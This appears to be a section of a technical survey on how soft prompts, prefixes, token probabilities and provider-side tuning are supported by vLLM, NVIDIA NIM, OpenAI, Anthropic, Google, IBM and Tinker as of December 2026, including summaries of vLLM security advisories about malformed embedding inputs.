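Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, train a soft prompt or prefix for it with gradients, and run the model with it. The same vectors work on someone else's server only if that server accepts them. As of December 2026, two server programs, vLLM and NVIDIA's NIM, allow operators to accept soft prompts from users. OpenAI and Anthropic document no such option for their closed models, and some of the newest closed models no longer return token probabilities either.

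### Sending a soft prompt to a server

vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how users can send embeddings instead of text, as a tensor (here, a table of numbers) with the shape

$$(\text{sequence length},\ \text{hidden size})$$

Each row is the embedding for one position, and the hidden size is the length of that embedding. The rows need not match any token in the vocabulary, so they can be the virtual tokens of a soft prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 164 kilobytes, or 218 after the software encodes it as text for the request.

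vLLM accepts these tables in two ways. The completions interface treats a table and a text in the same request as separate prompts, and it returns the result for the table first. The chat interface lets the user place several tables anywhere among the text parts of a message. The server reserves the right number of positions for each table and inserts the vectors there. This flexibility is useful because some methods need a particular position. Radevski and colleagues, for instance, put their steering tokens after the user's question.

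Another difference is that the chat interface adds markers around the user's vectors to show the model who is speaking, while the completions interface requires the user to include them. If the user also includes them in a chat request, the model receives two sets, which vLLM warns is incorrect input.

Both interfaces accept vectors only if the operator starts the server with the "enable-prompt-embeds" option. A customer of a company that uses vLLM can therefore send a soft prompt only if the company has turned this option on.

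NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in NIM, the company's packaged software for running models. NIM passes the vectors to vLLM through the same option, and the feature does not work when NIM runs on TRT-LLM or SGLang instead. NIM accepts vectors only through the completions interface and does not allow text in the same request. To combine a soft prompt with an ordinary question, the user must first convert the question into embeddings, which requires the model's embedding table. For Llama 3.1 8B, this table has about 525 million numbers, or 7% of the model. Users can download the table for an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model would have to publish part of its weights. Users of vLLM's completions interface also have to convert the question, but with vLLM's chat interface, the server converts it.

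NVIDIA presents the feature mainly as a way to protect private prompts, since the server receives vectors instead of text. The protection is weak if the vectors are ordinary embeddings, because anyone with the same embedding table can match each vector to its row and recover the text.

### Why a prefix does not fit

vLLM's table has only one vector per position. A prefix has separate keys and values at every layer, which input vectors generally cannot reproduce. The vLLM and NIM instructions therefore cover only some of the methods in this field:

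| Works with vectors at the input | Needs access to deeper layers |
|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Prefix-tuning |
| DisCup | Contrastive prefixes |
| Concept tokens | The distributional method and MAGIC |
| Steering tokens with a trained "and" | Prompt Gating |
| Black-Box Tuning | BBTv2 |

Black-Box Tuning also needs the model's scores. A user gains little from it when the server runs an open-weight model, because they can download the model and compute gradients themselves. It would be more useful if a company ran a private model on vLLM and let customers send vectors, since they could then search for a soft prompt without seeing the weights.

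Neither set of instructions describes a way to load trained keys and values. Other servers or extensions may offer one. Without one, the operator has to change the server's code or run the model with software that can write to the cache, as researchers do in experiments. A soft prompt works nearly as well as trained keys and values for simple classification with a large model, but the gap is larger with small models or difficult tasks.

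### Crashes caused by malformed vectors

vLLM's instructions warn that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server and add, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" Several security advisories explain the caution.

NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the most serious problem. Users can send vLLM a table in a compact format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. vLLM did not properly check whether those positions were inside the table. If an attacker listed a position outside it, the server would write to the wrong part of its memory when it expanded the table. This could crash the server and might have let the attacker run code on it.

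The first repair only switched the feature off by default, so servers that had it switched on could still crash, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check, but the check worked through a setting shared by the whole program. According to the security company Rapid7, several tables arriving at once could interfere with that setting and let an invalid one through. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.26.0.

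GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reports another fault, which did not require a malformed table. If the model used M-RoPE, a method of encoding positions, a request containing only vectors could shut down the whole server. Anyone with permission to use the completions interface could trigger the fault. It affected versions from 0.12.0 onward until 0.24.0 fixed it in 2026.

Similar problems affected the vectors that represent images. OSV's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) covers a crash that users could cause by sending image vectors of the wrong length. The server crashed because it checked how many dimensions a table had but not their sizes, according to vLLM's *DoS via incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026). A two-dimensional table with rows of 1,024 numbers, for example, would pass that check and then crash the server if the model needed rows of 4,096.

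These faults matter most on a shared server, where one customer's request can interrupt everyone else's. Developers have fixed each of these ordinary programming errors, so they are a better reason to install updates and restrict the feature than to reject trained vectors altogether. A harder problem for operators is that nobody can tell what a soft prompt does from the words nearest its vectors, as Khashabi and colleagues showed.

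### What closed models accept and return

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its output, so customers cannot send it a soft prompt. They also cannot use methods that adjust token probabilities, such as PREADD and proxy-tuning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

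Users of those three models thus have to turn off reasoning to get probabilities. Even if a service returned probabilities with reasoning on, they would be hard to use for steering, because they depend on the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, which the service usually hides. A small open model meant to correct those probabilities would have to score the same words without access to that text.

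Steering needs the probabilities of alternative tokens, and switching reasoning off has not always made them available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested earlier models with reasoning off. In one test, all four models returned the probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the user asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20, while its smaller version still failed. OpenAI's setting returns probabilities only for text the model has just written, so it cannot provide the loss for training a soft prompt on existing texts.

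Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude for software originally written for OpenAI's service. The interface accepts messages containing text and images. It never returns log-probabilities, even on request. It also ignores "logit_bias", a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, so users cannot use it to steer the choice of words. Each request returns exactly one reply, so generating 32 versions of a sentence and keeping the best, as Deng and colleagues did, would take 32 requests.

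Anthropic intends this interface mostly for testing, and its main interface has more features. The instructions direct developers to the main interface for prompt caching and guaranteed output formats, but not for log-probabilities. This suggests but does not prove that the main interface doesn't return log-probabilities either.

Google gave developers access to token probabilities from its Gemini models, then removed it from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, would return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that the two newer models returned no probabilities through either of Google's interfaces, although Gemini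 2.5 Flash still did. A reply in the thread said this was intentional for all 3.X models. The reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it agrees with J_Kvt's tests.

Users of these models are therefore limited to text-only methods such as prompt search and editing. Methods that need scores work mainly on open-weight models, where the user could train a soft prompt instead.

### Letting the provider train

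A customer who can send only text may still be able to use trained vectors if the provider trains and stores them, as IBM did on its watsonx.ai platform. IBM's *Prompt tuning* explains that the customer uploaded pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and could also supply text to initialize the soft prompt. IBM's software then trained the soft prompt with gradients on the frozen model, and the customer sent ordinary text to the tuned version. For example, a company could have trained a soft prompt on friendly replies to complaints and used it without handling a vector. IBM's service is the clearest evidence that customers do not need white-box access for prompt tuning. But the customer could choose only settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes, and IBM's instructions do not mention custom losses, which methods such as DisCup need.

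IBM announced on June 19, 2025 that prompt tuning in watsonx was deprecated, and removed it from all its data centers on October 16 (*What's new for watsonx as a Service*). Customers who run the platform on their own computers also lost it. Tripathy (2025) wrote in December, in *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available*, that upgrading to the new version would delete existing prompt-tuning deployments. IBM kept LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, and made both available in two more regions on October 24. These notices do not explain why IBM removed prompt tuning.

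Thinking Machines' Tinker gives customers much more control over training. The customer writes a program that supplies the data and the loss function, and can run it on a computer without a graphics card. Tinker runs the open-weight model, computes the gradients and updates the trained weights whenever the program sends a request. The models range from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters, and customers can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere.

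Tinker trains LoRA adapters, however, and its documentation does not mention soft prompts. The reason is unlikely to be technical, because training an adapter in the lowest layer already requires backpropagating through all the layers above it. A soft prompt would need only one further step, from the lowest layer to the input vectors. Since Tinker's models have open weights, customers can also train soft prompts on their own hardware, though few will have enough for the largest models.

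Google trains adapters for some of its closed models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example model and recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples. The customer can choose the adapter's size, the number of passes over the data and a learning-rate multiplier, and receives an endpoint for the tuned model when training ends. Google's simpler Gemini API has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which directs developers to the cloud service.

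### OpenAI ends self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service that Diao and colleagues compared with their prompt search in 2022. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was restricting self-serve fine-tuning in three stages:

- **May 7, 2026:** Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
- **July 2, 2026:** Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones.
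- **January 6, 2027:** The remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quoted an email that describes this as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". The announcement covers only self-serve training, so OpenAI may still train models for some customers by private agreement.

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, along with all fine-tuned versions of them, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trained one of these models on the last possible day could use it for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity.

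Model retirements also affect methods that need only text. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on September 28, 2026 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23 (*Deprecations*). These are the two OpenAI models that Yu and colleagues steered with their editor. Users can move an editor or a written prompt to a newer model and test it there, but they can't move an adapter that exists only on the provider's servers. A soft prompt for a downloaded open-weight model keeps working as long as the user keeps the model.

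### Services and access in December 2026

The table shows the position on December 5, 2026. A dash means that the documentation cited above does not settle the point.

| Service | Trained vectors in requests | Token probabilities | Training by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer (white-box access) | Soft prompts and prefixes | All | Not needed |
| vLLM, with the option switched on (vector-input access) | Soft prompts | – | None |
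| NVIDIA NIM on vLLM, with the option switched on (vector-input access) | Soft prompts, without text in the same request | The reply has a field for them | None |
| Tinker | None documented | – | LoRA, with the customer's own loss |
| IBM watsonx.ai | None documented | – | LoRA and QLoRA; prompt tuning ended in 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (text-only access) | None documented | None | – |
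| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (score access) | None documented | Only with reasoning off | – |
| OpenAI, older tunable models | None documented | – | Existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Anthropic, Claude through the compatibility interface (text-only access) | None documented | None | – |
| Google, Gemini 3.X (text-only access) | None documented | None, according to a forum reply | Adapters for some models, through Google Cloud |
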